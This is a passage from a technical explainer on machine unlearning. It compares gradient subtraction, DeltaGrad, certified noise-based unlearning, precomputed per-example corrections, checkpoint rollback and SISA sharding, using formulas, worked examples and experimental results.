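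Adding up the earlier gradients first would reduce the $s-1$ products to one, but this saves little computation if the example appeared early. For larger batches, Thudi and colleagues estimate the computation at $1/b$ of that needed for training. This estimate looks too low, because each later Hessian is an average over a whole batch.

Single-gradient unlearning and gradient ascent both use only gradients from the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* shows why these gradients are not enough, in general, to reproduce the retrained model. It analyses two linear regression models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. When both undergo the same gradient ascent procedure, their predictions eventually diverge exponentially, so they cannot both match the same retrained model.

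The researchers found similar divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each base model on four datasets in sequence, changing the position of the safety data each time, and then unlearned the safety data. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of safe refusals by 14.9 when the safety data came first and by 2.9 when it came last. The proof does not cover methods that prepare for unlearning during training. An update log contains the missing information about order, but plain subtraction does not use it.

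### Predicting and reducing the error

Since the second sum is so expensive to remove, Thudi and colleagues estimated its size and looked for ways to make it smaller. They kept only the largest terms and assumed that the parameters moved steadily from start to finish. The result, which they call the unlearning error, is

$$e = \eta^2 \cdot \frac{\lVert w_T - w_0 \rVert_2}{T} \cdot \sigma_{\text{avg}} \cdot \frac{T^2 - T}{2}$$

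where $\sigma_{\text{avg}}$ is the average, over the training steps, of the largest factor by which the Hessian can stretch a vector. The error increases with the learning rate, the number of steps, the distance the parameters travelled and the curvature. It is zero after a single step or if there is no curvature.

The trainer can calculate $e$ without a retrained model and before anyone requests a deletion. Because $e$ includes no information about the forgotten example, the trainer can use it to compare training runs but not to identify which examples are harder to remove. The formula also appears to have the wrong power of the learning rate. The derivation replaces a sum of gradients with a share of the parameter change, which already includes one factor of $\eta$, so the formula should contain $\eta$ rather than $\eta^2$. This does not affect comparisons between runs with the same learning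 rate.

In experiments, the unlearning error given by the formula correlated strongly with the verification error. Thudi and colleagues trained image classifiers in 160 configurations and removed one batch from each by single-gradient unlearning. The correlation was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100. For amnesiac unlearning, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.81 over 104 configurations. The update formula printed for the single-gradient experiments takes the gradient at the final parameters instead of the starting ones, so these experiments tested something closer to one step of gradient ascent than to the method derived from the expansion.

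Training for fewer steps reduces the unlearning error but also lowers accuracy. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, did not consistently help and often increased the error. It keeps the final weights small, but not necessarily close to their starting values.

The penalty that worked, called the standard deviation loss, adds $\gamma$ times the standard deviation of the model's raw output scores to the loss on each example. It discourages the model from scoring one class far above the others, so the parameters need to move less. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, measured over one epoch after ten epochs of training.

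| Penalty strength $\gamma$ | Unlearning error, ResNet-18 | Accuracy, ResNet-18 | Unlearning error, VGG-19 | Accuracy, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132.5 | 77.1% | 141.7 | 77.7% |
| 1 | 101.8 | 74.5% | 123.2 | 76.8% |
| 5 | 98.3 | 73.2% | 113.3 | 77.2% |
| 10 | 90.7 | 69.1% | 107.9 | 74.1% |
| 20 | 11.5 | 34.7% | 27.9 | 31.2% |

The large reductions at the bottom of the table are of little value because those models learned very little, which left little to unlearn. At moderate strengths, the penalty reduced the error by 13 to 26 percent and lowered accuracy by up to four percentage points.

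The penalty worked much better on DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that the researchers fine-tuned to classify film reviews. One setting reduced the verification error from 4.35 to 0.57 and left accuracy at 92 percent. The model had reached its peak accuracy before the epoch in which the researchers measured the error, so it had little left to learn. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy to 85 percent and barely reduced the verification error any further.

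### Momentum and Adam

Thudi and colleagues trained without momentum, Adam, learning-rate schedules or data augmentation, because their derivation assumes plain SGD with a constant learning rate. The code they adapted normally reaches 93 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 77 percent for their unpenalized ResNet-18. Trainers are unlikely to give up that much accuracy for easier unlearning. With momentum or Adam, the logged updates no longer correspond to single batches.

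SGD with momentum moves along a running total of past gradients:

$$v_t = \mu v_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta v_t$$

With $\mu = 0.9$, the gradient from batch $s$ enters the update at step $s$ at full weight, the next update at 0.9, the one after at 0.81, and so on. These weights add up to 10, so in a long run the update at step $s$ contains only a tenth of the gradient's direct contribution. Subtracting $\Delta_s$ leaves the other nine tenths in the model. It also removes part of what earlier batches contributed, because their gradients were still in the running total at step $s$.

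A trainer who logs gradients instead of updates can correct for this. Over a long run, the direct contribution of batch $s$ is about $-10\,\eta\, g_s$, and the trainer can subtract all of it, but path dependence is still a problem.

The same correction does not work with Adam, because removing a batch would also change the divisor in every later update. After subtraction, both of Adam's running averages still contain traces of the batch, which affect any fine-tuning that continues with the old optimizer state. Adam may also make the later steps less predictable. Kwok and colleagues found in image-classification experiments that networks trained with Adam were more sensitive to small disturbances than those trained with SGD.

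### When subtraction is exact

Subtraction is exact under plain SGD if the loss is linear in the parameters. The Hessian is then zero, so every factor in the propagation formula is $I$, and later gradients do not depend on earlier updates. But a linear loss that is not constant has no minimum, so training would move the parameters in the same direction forever. In practice, the linear case is useful only as an approximation, when the later steps are so few or so small that the gradient barely changes.

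Models built from fixed sums over the data, like those in Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, also allow exact subtraction. A naive Bayes spam filter, for instance, needs only the number of spam and legitimate messages and how many of each contain a given word. To forget a message, the operator subtracts it from these counts and recalculates the probabilities. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, Cao and Yang cut the time to forget a sample from over a day to less than a second.

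A project abstract published by CPS-VO, a research network for cyber-physical systems, describes naive Bayes as "non-adaptive", meaning that the learner decides in advance which sums it needs. SGD also adds up gradients over each batch, but it cannot decide those sums in advance because each gradient depends on the weights produced by earlier updates.

The last exact case applies to any optimizer. Subtracting the final update from the finished model gives the parameters before that step, and earlier steps can be undone the same way. If the forgotten data appeared only in the last 50 steps, undoing those steps in reverse order returns the model to a state that the data never influenced. This also removes what the retained examples contributed in those steps, so the trainer has to restore the optimizer state from the same point and run the retained examples' batches again to obtain the fully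 retrained model.

Rounding can prevent subtraction from restoring a parameter's exact earlier value. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds an update of 0.4 to a parameter of 100. It rounds the result, 100.4, to 100. Subtracting 0.4 later gives 99.6 instead of the original 100. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the same thing happens when updates are tiny compared with the parameters.

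Running the training steps backwards without a log is much less stable. In the one-parameter example, the reverse of a step is $w_{t-1} = 2w_t - x_t$, so each reversed step doubles any rounding error. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) reports that reversing SGD with momentum "fails utterly" in practice for a related reason. Each multiplication by $\mu$ discards some of the last digits of the running total, and the errors grow exponentially during reversal. Reversal works only if the trainer stores the discarded digits during training.

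## Recomputing the later steps from cached gradients

Subtraction fails because it leaves the later updates unchanged. A trainer who has cached the parameters and gradients of every step can instead estimate what each later update would have been without the forget set. *DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) does this by replaying the whole training history but computing the full gradient at only some of the steps.

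### How DeltaGrad rebuilds a step

Let $w_t$ be the cached parameters of the original run and $u_t$ those of the new run, which starts from the same point, $u_0 = w_0$. In the simplest case, every step uses all $n$ training examples, and $r$ of them have to go. Retraining would average the gradient over the $n-r$ retained examples, which is nearly all the data. DeltaGrad writes the same average as the total over all examples minus the part that belongs to the forget set $F$:

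$$u_t = u_{t-1} - \frac{\eta}{n-r}\left[\, n\,\bar g(u_{t-1}) - \sum_{i \in F} g_i(u_{t-1}) \right]$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average gradient over all $n$ examples and $g_i$ is the gradient on example $i$. Wu and colleagues call this the "leave-r-out" gradient. The sum over $F$ takes only $r$ gradient computations. The average over all examples would take $n$, but the trainer already has its value at the old parameters $w_{t-1}$ and only has to correct it for the gap between the two runs:

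$$\bar g(u_{t-1}) \approx \bar g(w_{t-1}) + Q\,(u_{t-1} - w_{t-1})$$

The matrix $Q$ approximates the Hessian, so the product is the estimated change in the gradient across the gap.

In the one-parameter example, the parameter in the run without the 8 is 1 just before the update on the last data point, 6. In the original run it was 3 at that step, so the cached gradient was $3 - 6 = -3$. The difference between the two parameter values is $1 - 3 = -2$ and the Hessian is 1, so the corrected gradient is $-3 - 2 = -5$. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update moves the parameter from 1 to 3.5, which matches the result of retraining, whereas subtraction was off by 3.

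With smaller batches, the trainer caches each batch's gradient and applies the same formula within the batch. If a batch contained only forgotten examples, DeltaGrad skips that batch's step.

### Estimating curvature with L-BFGS

DeltaGrad needs only the product of the Hessian and the current gap, not the whole Hessian. It estimates this product with L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), a standard method that infers curvature from pairs of differences. Whenever DeltaGrad computes a full gradient exactly, it can compare the two runs and record the differences in parameters, $\Delta w$, and in gradients, $\Delta g$. For a single parameter, the curvature is $\Delta g / \Delta w$. At the second step of the example, both differences are $-4$, which gives the correct curvature of 1.

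With many parameters, one pair shows only how the Hessian acts along one direction. L-BFGS therefore starts from the guess that the curvature is the same in every direction and adjusts $Q$ for each stored pair:

$$Q \leftarrow Q - \frac{Q\,\Delta w\,\Delta w^{\top} Q}{\Delta w^{\top} Q\,\Delta w} + \frac{\Delta g\,\Delta g^{\top}}{\Delta g^{\top} \Delta w}$$

The subtraction removes the old estimate along $\Delta w$, and the addition replaces it with what the trainer observed, so $Q\,\Delta w = \Delta g$ then holds exactly. The computer never writes out the matrix. It computes the product from the stored vectors in about $6mp$ operations for $m$ pairs and $p$ parameters. Wu and colleagues kept only two pairs. That can be enough because the gap changes gradually, so the current gap probably points in much the same direction as the recent ones.

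L-BFGS needs accurate pairs to start with, and estimation errors build up from step to step. DeltaGrad therefore computes exact gradients throughout a burn-in period of $j_0$ steps and then once every $T_0$ steps. This means the trainer must keep the retained data as well as the cache. After a deletion, the trainer replaces the cached history with the history from the new run, because otherwise the next request would start from a history that still includes the deleted examples.

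### What the theorem guarantees

Wu and colleagues proved that, after enough steps of full-batch training, the distance between DeltaGrad's parameters and the retrained ones is $o(r/n)$, meaning that it becomes negligible compared with $r/n$ as the deleted share shrinks. An untouched model is typically about $r/n$ away from the retrained one, just as removing $r$ of $n$ numbers shifts their average by roughly that proportion. DeltaGrad is therefore provably better than doing nothing when the deleted share is small enough, but the theorem doesn't give a threshold.

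The proof assumes that the loss on every example is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. It also requires a small learning rate, gradients of limited size, a Hessian that changes smoothly, and stored pairs that point in sufficiently different directions. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets the convexity condition, but neural networks do not.

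For SGD with batches of $b$ examples, the guarantee weakens to $o(r/n + b^{-1/4})$ and holds only with high probability. The extra term shrinks very slowly as batches grow, from about 0.35 for batches of 64 to 0.1 for batches of 10,200, which is still ten times $r/n$ when 1 percent of the data is deleted. For batch training, the theorem therefore doesn't rule out that the original model was already as close to the retrained model as DeltaGrad's result is, and the evidence for DeltaGrad comes from experiments.

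### Speed and accuracy on logistic regression

The researchers trained logistic regression models on four datasets: MNIST, covtype (forest types), HIGGS (simulated particle collisions) and RCV1 (news articles). They used batches of 10,200 examples, or 16,384 for RCV1, and deleted up to 1 percent of the data at once. DeltaGrad's parameters were less than 0.0001 from the retrained ones, and test accuracy matched to within 0.01 percentage points. They also deleted 100 examples one after another, and the last two columns of the table give the resulting distances from the retrained model.

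| Dataset | Exact gradient every | Speed-up over retraining | Distance, original model | Distance, DeltaGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 steps | 2.6 times | 0.0050 | 0.00014 |
| covtype | 5 steps | 2 times | 0.0070 | 0.00002 |
| HIGGS | 3 steps | 1.6 times | 0.000025 | 0.0000017 |
| RCV1 | 10 steps | 6.5 times | 0.0119 | 0.0000035 |

DeltaGrad removed most of the difference on all four datasets, though HIGGS was an easy test because the model chose correctly between its two classes only 53 percent of the time. On MNIST, the 100 separate deletions left a larger error than deleting 600 images (1 percent) at once, so errors seem to accumulate over repeated requests.

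DeltaGrad also remained accurate for a deletion far outside the theorem's range. With 20 percent of MNIST removed, the distance between DeltaGrad's model and the retrained model was around 0.001, while the original model was around 0.1 from the retrained one. The update took 1.53 seconds and retraining took 2.27, so DeltaGrad was about 1.5 times as fast (the paper reports 1.67).

If the estimated steps took no time, computing one exact gradient every five steps would make DeltaGrad nearly five times as fast as retraining. The speedup on a graphics processor (GPU) was well short of that. L-BFGS multiplies many small matrices, and GPUs speed up those multiplications much less than large ones. Computing gradients for a handful of forgotten examples also has fixed overhead, such as copying the data to the GPU and starting the computation, that hardly depends on the number of examples. With smaller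 batches, an exact gradient takes less time, so these overheads offset more of the time saved by skipping it.

*Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2021), an independent comparison, was less favourable to DeltaGrad. It tested DeltaGrad against two Newton methods, Fisher and Influence, which ignore the training history and use the finished model's gradient and Hessian to move its parameters to where the loss on the retained data should be lowest. On covtype and HIGGS, which have few features, the Newton methods were up to about 200 and 50 times as fast as retraining, while DeltaGrad was slower than retraining. The deletions were larger than in the original experiments and concentrated on outliers from one class, which may account for some of the difference. On two datasets with 2,000 or more features, where inverting a Hessian takes much longer, DeltaGrad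 was 2.9 and 2.5 times as fast as retraining when it computed exact gradients only every 50 steps.

### What breaks in deep networks

Wu and colleagues also tested DeltaGrad on MNIST using a network with one hidden layer of 300 neurons, and it was 1.4 times as fast as retraining. They had to compute exact gradients for the first quarter of the run and at every second step after that, or 62.5 percent of all steps, so the speed-up could not have exceeded 1.6. For more complicated models, they recommend a burn-in of up to half the run and an exact gradient at every step or every second step. A burn-in of half the run with every second step exact after that limits the speed-up to 1.33, and computing every step exactly gives no speed-up.

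The L-BFGS formula divides by $\Delta g^{\top}\Delta w$, which is positive when the loss curves upwards across the gap. In a neural network it can be zero or negative, and the formula then no longer gives a usable estimate. The version of DeltaGrad for networks checks for this, discards the pair and continues with exact gradients. Networks also have kinks where a neuron switches on or off, so the gradient can jump even when the gap is small. DeltaGrad therefore also checks whether predicted changes look too large, and computes another exact gradient when they do. Both checks protect accuracy but make the method slower.

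The estimate also depends on the two runs staying close together. Kwok and colleagues found that tiny early disturbances can send a network to a different solution, which suggests that the runs will often not stay close. According to Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, DeltaGrad also does not support momentum or Adam, so it cannot be applied to language models trained in the usual way.

The largest network in the DeltaGrad paper is the 152-layer ResNet152, but the researchers trained only its last layer. This is logistic regression on fixed inputs, so it does not test any of the above. DeltaGrad was up to three times as fast in this experiment.

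### What certification by noise means

DeltaGrad leaves a small error, and someone who inspected the parameters closely might still find traces of the deleted data in it. Certified unlearning hides this error under random noise and proves that the result is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-indistinguishable from a retrained model with the same kind of noise. The usual recipe adds an independent, normally distributed number to every parameter, with standard deviation

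$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\Delta$ is an upper bound on the distance between the unlearned and retrained parameters. The noise turns each model into a cloud of possible models. When the clouds are much wider than the distance between their centres, almost any model drawn from one could equally well have come from the other.

The certificate is a proof about the procedure and depends on the bound $\Delta$, which has to come from a theorem and its assumptions. The noise also moves the model much farther than the error it hides. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$ is about $3.8\Delta$ for each parameter. In a model with 7,850 parameters, the combined noise moves the model a distance of about $335\Delta$.

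Wu and colleagues proposed a similar scheme for DeltaGrad with noise from a Laplace distribution. When Mahadevan and Mathioudakis used normally distributed noise instead, DeltaGrad lost more accuracy than either of the Newton methods, Fisher and Influence. At the highest noise level on MNIST, their measure of lost accuracy reached about 79 percent for DeltaGrad, 40 percent for Fisher and 19 percent for Influence. DeltaGrad's noise is equally strong in every direction, whereas Fisher adapts its noise to the curvature. Influence adds its noise to the training loss, so training can partly compensate for it.

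Researchers are still trying to reduce this damage. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) adds the noise to one block of parameters at a time. In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, Doikov and Koloskova (2026) vary the noise by direction. They prove that their method reaches certified unlearning quickly, but the proof covers only linear models such as logistic regression.

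### A stored correction for every example

DeltaGrad does its computation after a deletion request arrives, whereas *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does it beforehand. For each training example, the method uses the propagation formula to compute a vector that estimates how the final parameters would have changed if the example had been missing. To delete a set of examples, the trainer adds the sum of their vectors to the final parameters, then adds noise. This deletion step requires no training data or gradients.

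"Hessian-free" means that the method multiplies the Hessian by a vector without ever building the Hessian. It does this by differentiating the dot product of the gradient and the vector, which takes about as long as computing a gradient. The method goes through training from start to finish, keeping one running vector per example. At each step, it multiplies every running vector by $(I - \eta H)$ and adds the contributions from the current batch.

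Computing one such product per example at every step takes about 1.1 billion products for 60,000 images, batches of 64 and 20 epochs, while training itself takes fewer than 19,000 steps. The trainer then has to store, for every example, a vector with as many entries as the model has parameters. *Mo' Memory, Mo' Problems* (2025) describes this as infeasible for models that learn from a continuous stream with far more examples than parameters. Qiao and colleagues suggest storing one vector per user instead, if users will always withdraw all their data together.

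In the one-parameter example, the vectors for 8, 2 and 6 are $-1$, $+0.5$ and $-1.5$. Adding any one of them to 4.5 gives the exact retrained value. Deleting both the 8 and the 2 gives $4.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 4$, but a model trained on the 6 alone ends at 3. The vector for the 8 is correct only if the step on the 2 still happens and halves the 8's effect, and the vector for the 2 is correct only if the 8 has already moved the model. Qiao and colleagues prove that the vectors for several examples add up to the vector for the whole group, but the group vector is itself an approximation and can differ from the effect of retraining. DeltaGrad would get this case right because it reruns the remaining step from the correct position. In realistic batches each example contributes little to the Hessian, so the discrepancy should be much smaller for modest deletions.

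The two methods also approximate slightly different retrained models. When an example is removed from a batch, DeltaGrad averages over the remaining examples. Qiao and colleagues still divide by the original batch size, so the remaining examples keep their original weights.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The error bound for this method depends on $\rho$, the largest factor by which a training step can multiply the gap between two runs. If the loss is strongly convex and the learning rate is small enough, $\rho$ is below 1 and the bound shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The proof also assumes that the learning rate falls by a constant factor at each step. But under these assumptions the example's original effect on the model shrinks at the same rate, so the theorem does not show that adding the correction is better than leaving the model alone.

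The experiments give better evidence. Qiao and colleagues deleted 30 percent of the training images from two MNIST models and compared the predicted change in loss on those images with the change after retraining. The correlation was 0.96 for logistic regression and 0.74 for a small convolutional network (CNN), a type of image classifier. They then tested the complete method, including noise, by deleting 20 percent of the images one at a time:

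| | Logistic regression | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy setting | $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0.001$ | $\varepsilon = 100$, $\delta = 0.1$ |
| Precomputation | 220 s | 534 s |
| Deletion | 0.007 s | 0.027 s |
| Retraining, from the reported speed-ups | 682 s | 692 s |
| Accuracy after deletion | 87.5% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy after retraining | 87.75% | 93.75% |

The reported speed-up of 25,821 times for the CNN excludes precomputation. With precomputation included, the method took 534 seconds, compared with 692 for the baseline, even though the deletions covered a fifth of the data. The stored vectors took up only 0.08 gigabytes, but this was for about 1,000 training images, and the precomputation grows with the square of the number of images. The method is most useful when a request needs an immediate response and the trainer can do the slow part in advance.

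The CNN's certificate guarantees almost nothing, because at $\varepsilon = 100$ the definition allows an outcome to be $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as likely under one procedure as under the other. The error bound used to set the noise may not hold either. The proof does not require convexity, but Qiao and colleagues write that they know of no popular non-convex problem that meets all its conditions. They also found that learning rates above 0.1 could increase the error substantially.

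Without noise, the method worked well on one larger network and poorly on another. The researchers deleted 50 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters. The corrected model was 0.06 away from the retrained one and had practically the same test accuracy, 79.6 percent. Gradient ascent produced a model only 0.11 away, but its accuracy fell to 41 percent, so a small distance doesn't guarantee similar accuracy. On a set of 984 face photographs, where training was less stable, deleting 50 images with the stored vectors left a test accuracy of 71.9 percent, compared with 80.9 percent after retraining.

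### Larger models and other optimizers

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) applies stored statistics of this kind to language models, but not for unlearning. It uses the same product of $(I - \eta H)$ factors to estimate how much each training example changed a model's loss on a given text. Each Hessian is replaced with a combination of gradients, which makes it possible to work backwards from the last step. An example's vector is its own gradient minus the vectors of later examples, each weighted by how similar the two examples' gradients are. If many later documents cover the same subject, an early document's effect shrinks, because the model would have learned the material anyway.

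They applied this to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1 percent of a large text collection called the Pile. Storing a full vector for every example was infeasible, so they compressed the gradients. A compressed vector is enough to estimate a change in loss, which is a single number, but deletion is harder because it has to correct all 410 million parameters.

Work on certified deletion has mostly been on convex models. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies errors that build up over a series of requests. It shows that if the loss is strongly convex, two or three approximate Newton steps per deletion are enough, with high probability.

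In *Form and Function*, Stewart (2026) studies unlearning in a model that learns from a data stream with L-BFGS, an optimizer whose memory of curvature pairs influences every future update. Stewart deleted random examples from a simulated stream and measured how far the parameters and pairs together were from those of a learner that had never seen the examples. The error was 188 with no correction and rose to 322 when Stewart corrected only the parameters, because the new parameters no longer matched the old pairs. Dropping the affected pairs made no difference, since the deleted examples were old enough that their pairs had already left the memory. Replaying the stream without the deleted examples for five times the length of the optimizer's memory reduced the error to 0.007.

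## Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the data was seen

Rollback avoids having to correct any updates, but it requires a checkpoint saved before training used the forget set. Such a checkpoint contains no trace of that set, so the trainer can load it, discard everything that came later in the original run, and train on the retained examples from there.

Abdullah X's rule is to find the earliest step whose batch contained an example to be forgotten, then load the latest checkpoint saved before that step. In the one-parameter example, deleting the 2 means going back to $w = 4$, the value after the step on the 8. The step on the 6 then gives $4 + 0.5 \times (6 - 4) = 5$, which equals the retrained value. Deleting the 8 means going back to 0 and repeating the whole run without it.

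The checkpoint has to include the optimizer state. The trainer also has to delete later checkpoints from the original run, because they still reflect the forgotten data. During the rerun, the trainer has to save new checkpoints for future unlearning requests. Whether the result matches a retrained model bit for bit depends on how precisely the trainer repeats the remaining steps.

### How much training a deletion repeats

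Suppose training goes through the data once and the $m$ forgotten examples fall at random positions. They cut the run into $m+1$ stretches, which have the same length on average. Only the first stretch is free of forgotten data, so even with a checkpoint before every step, the trainer has to repeat an expected share of about

$$1 - \frac{1}{m+1} = \frac{m}{m+1}$$

Most models other than large language models are trained for many epochs. If the trainer reshuffles the data for each of $E$ epochs, every example appears once in the first epoch, on average halfway through. Rollback then saves an average of half an epoch out of $E$, so a single deletion repeats $1 - \frac{1}{2E}$ of the training. For $m$ deletions, the repeated share is $1 - \frac{1}{E(m+1)}$.

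| Deleted examples | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 95% |
| 5 | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |

Abdullah X measured the effect on Pythia 160M, a small language model, over one more epoch of training on Wikipedia text. The run had 1,266 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 250 steps.

| Deleted examples | Position in the run | Restart from step | Share repeated |
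|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Early | 0 | 100% |
| 203 | Middle | 250 | 80.3% |
| 203 | Late | 750 | 40.8% |
| 1,013 | Random | 0 | 100% |

In a similar run with the larger Pythia 2.8B, a random 5 percent of the examples first affected training at step 2. The rerun took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original. Rollback saves a lot of computation only when the unwanted data entered training late.

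### Splitting the data into shards and slices

Bourtoule and colleagues developed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which is organized so that any given example is left out of much of it.

The trainer divides the data at random into $S$ shards and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange no gradients, so an example can affect only the model for its own shard. The trainer also cuts each shard into $R$ slices and trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on until training covers the whole shard. It saves a checkpoint before adding each new slice. The predicted class for a new input is the one that receives the most votes from the $S$ models.

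When someone asks to delete an example, the trainer finds its shard and slice, loads the checkpoint saved just before that slice was added, and repeats the later stages without the example. The models trained on other shards don't change. In ordinary training, every example has appeared by the end of the first epoch, but here an example in a shard's last slice appears only in the last stage.

Slicing requires a model, such as a neural network, that can continue training from a saved state when new data arrives. A decision tree can't, because new data may change its first split, and the trainer would then have to rebuild the whole tree.

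The savings depend on how many examples each stage processes. If every stage runs for the same number of epochs, stage $i$, which processes $i$ slices, takes $i$ units of work, so training one model takes $R(R+1)/2$ units. With four slices, the total is 10 units.

| Slice of the deleted example | Stages repeated | Units of work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 9 | 1.1 |
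| 3 | 3 and 4 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

In the best case, the example is in the last slice, and the trainer repeats only the last stage, which takes $R$ units. The speed-up is then

$$\frac{R(R+1)/2}{R} = \frac{R+1}{2}$$

Since each model also accounts for only $1/S$ of the total training, the best case for sharding and slicing together is $(R+1)S/2$.

The average speed-up is much lower, because an example is equally likely to be in any slice and deleting one from an early slice means repeating nearly all of the shard's training. Bourtoule and colleagues show that, with $R$ slices, the expected share of a shard's training to repeat is $\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}$, so slicing alone can never make deletion more than 1.5 times as fast on average. With 20 shards and 50 slices, the best-case speed-up for one deletion is 510 and the average is about 30. This setup also produces 1,000 checkpoints.

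### Several requests at once

If $K$ requests arrive together, the expected share of models to retrain has the same form as the share of affected batches in amnesiac unlearning, with $1/S$ in place of $b/n$:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K$$

Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards with 50 slices on three datasets: Purchase (shopping records), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories). The third column of the table shows the formula's predictions for sharding without slicing.

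| Dataset | Requests | Speed-up expected from sharding alone | Reported speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 8 | 3.0 | 4.63 | Under 2 points |
| SVHN | 18 | 1.7 | 2.45 | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.2 | 1.36 | 19.45 points (top-5) |

The speed-up on ImageNet is low mainly because of the number of deletion requests. The researchers deleted 0.003 percent of each dataset, so the largest dataset had the most requests spread over the same 20 shards. With 4 requests on a smaller version of ImageNet, the speed-up was 8.01. Slicing also helps less as requests accumulate, because a shard with several deletions has to restart from the earliest affected slice.

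The advantage over full retraining disappears at about three requests per shard, or 60 for 20 shards. By then, about 95 percent of the shards contain a deleted example. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that real requests are much rarer. They cite Google figures that suggest a rate of about one per million examples, or one or two requests for ImageNet.

### Where the accuracy goes

Nearly all the accuracy loss comes from sharding. Each model learns from only $1/S$ of the data, and voting recovers only part of the lost accuracy. On the three simpler datasets, MNIST, Purchase and SVHN, the loss exceeded 5 percentage points only with more than 20 shards. ImageNet has about 1,280 images per category, so with 20 shards each model trains on about 64 of them.

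The ImageNet figures are for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the model's five best guesses. A single model trained on all the data reached 92.87 percent. Across the ImageNet tests, majority voting lost an average of 16.14 points. Averaging the models' probabilities for each category instead of counting votes reduced the loss to 11.77 points, because a vote records only a model's first choice.

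On SVHN and Purchase, sliced and unsliced models reached the same accuracy when they had the same total amount of training. Matching that amount takes nearly twice as many epochs with slicing, because the early epochs cover only part of the shard. With too few epochs, models with more slices were less accurate.

Small datasets may be an exception. *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022) applied SISA to text classification with 5 shards and 16 slices. When only part of the training data was available, an ordinary BERT language model did much better than the SISA models. The researchers suspect that the SISA models overfitted the slices they had seen many times. But the experiment also used shards, so slicing may not be the cause.

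Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the accuracy loss from sharding with transfer learning. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet and used SISA only to adapt it to CIFAR-100. With 10 shards, accuracy fell by about 4 points for the first guess and under 1 point for the top five. This problem is easier than the original one, with half as many shards and a tenth as many categories. Most of the learning also happens outside SISA, so deleting an ImageNet image would mean retraining the starting network and everything built on it. The method is therefore suitable when nobody will ask to delete the pretraining data.

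A trainer could also train on one shard and discard the rest. Most deletion requests would then concern data the model never used, and deletion would take $S$ times less work than under SISA. Bourtoule and colleagues found this option consistently less accurate than SISA, but it is a fair test of whether the other $S-1$ models are worth having. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, still describes the choice of $S$ as an unresolved dilemma because more shards reduce the work per deletion but leave more models to train and maintain.

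### Requests that depend on the model

SISA is exact in the sense that, after a deletion, its ensemble has the same distribution as a SISA ensemble trained only on the retained set. This guarantee assumes that people choose their deletions independently of the random division into shards. A SISA ensemble may also be less accurate than an ordinary model trained on the same data, as on ImageNet.

Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, point out that people may ask for deletion because of what a published model reveals about them. Suppose someone can tell from the models' predictions which shard each photograph is in, and requests the deletion of all the cat photographs in shard 1 and all the dog photographs in shard 2. The remaining photographs are then sorted by species. A new SISA run would assign them to shards at random and almost never divide them this way,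 so the models left after deletion do not follow the same distribution as retrained ones.

Gupta and colleagues demonstrated this failure on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They fix it by adding noise to the published predictions, so that the predictions reveal little about the random division. In their experiments, less noise than their theorem requires was enough to defeat the attack. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) argues that Gupta and colleagues' definition is still too weak, and constructs an algorithm that satisfies it but exposes deleted records.

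### Putting likely deletions where they cost least

A trainer who knows which examples people are likely to withdraw can improve on dividing the data into shards at random. Bourtoule and colleagues sort the examples by their probability of deletion, then fill each shard until its expected number of deletion requests reaches a fixed limit. This puts examples that are unlikely to be deleted in a few large shards, and those more likely to be deleted in small shards that are quick to retrain.

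They tested this on SVHN with an imagined company operating in three countries. Users in one country, with 10 percent of the data, were ten times as likely to request deletion as users in the largest. The method produced 19 shards and reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy was 94.4 percent, compared with 95.7 percent for uniform shards. The researchers also warn that grouping people this way may make predictions less fair, since people whom a model treats badly may be the most likely to request deletion.

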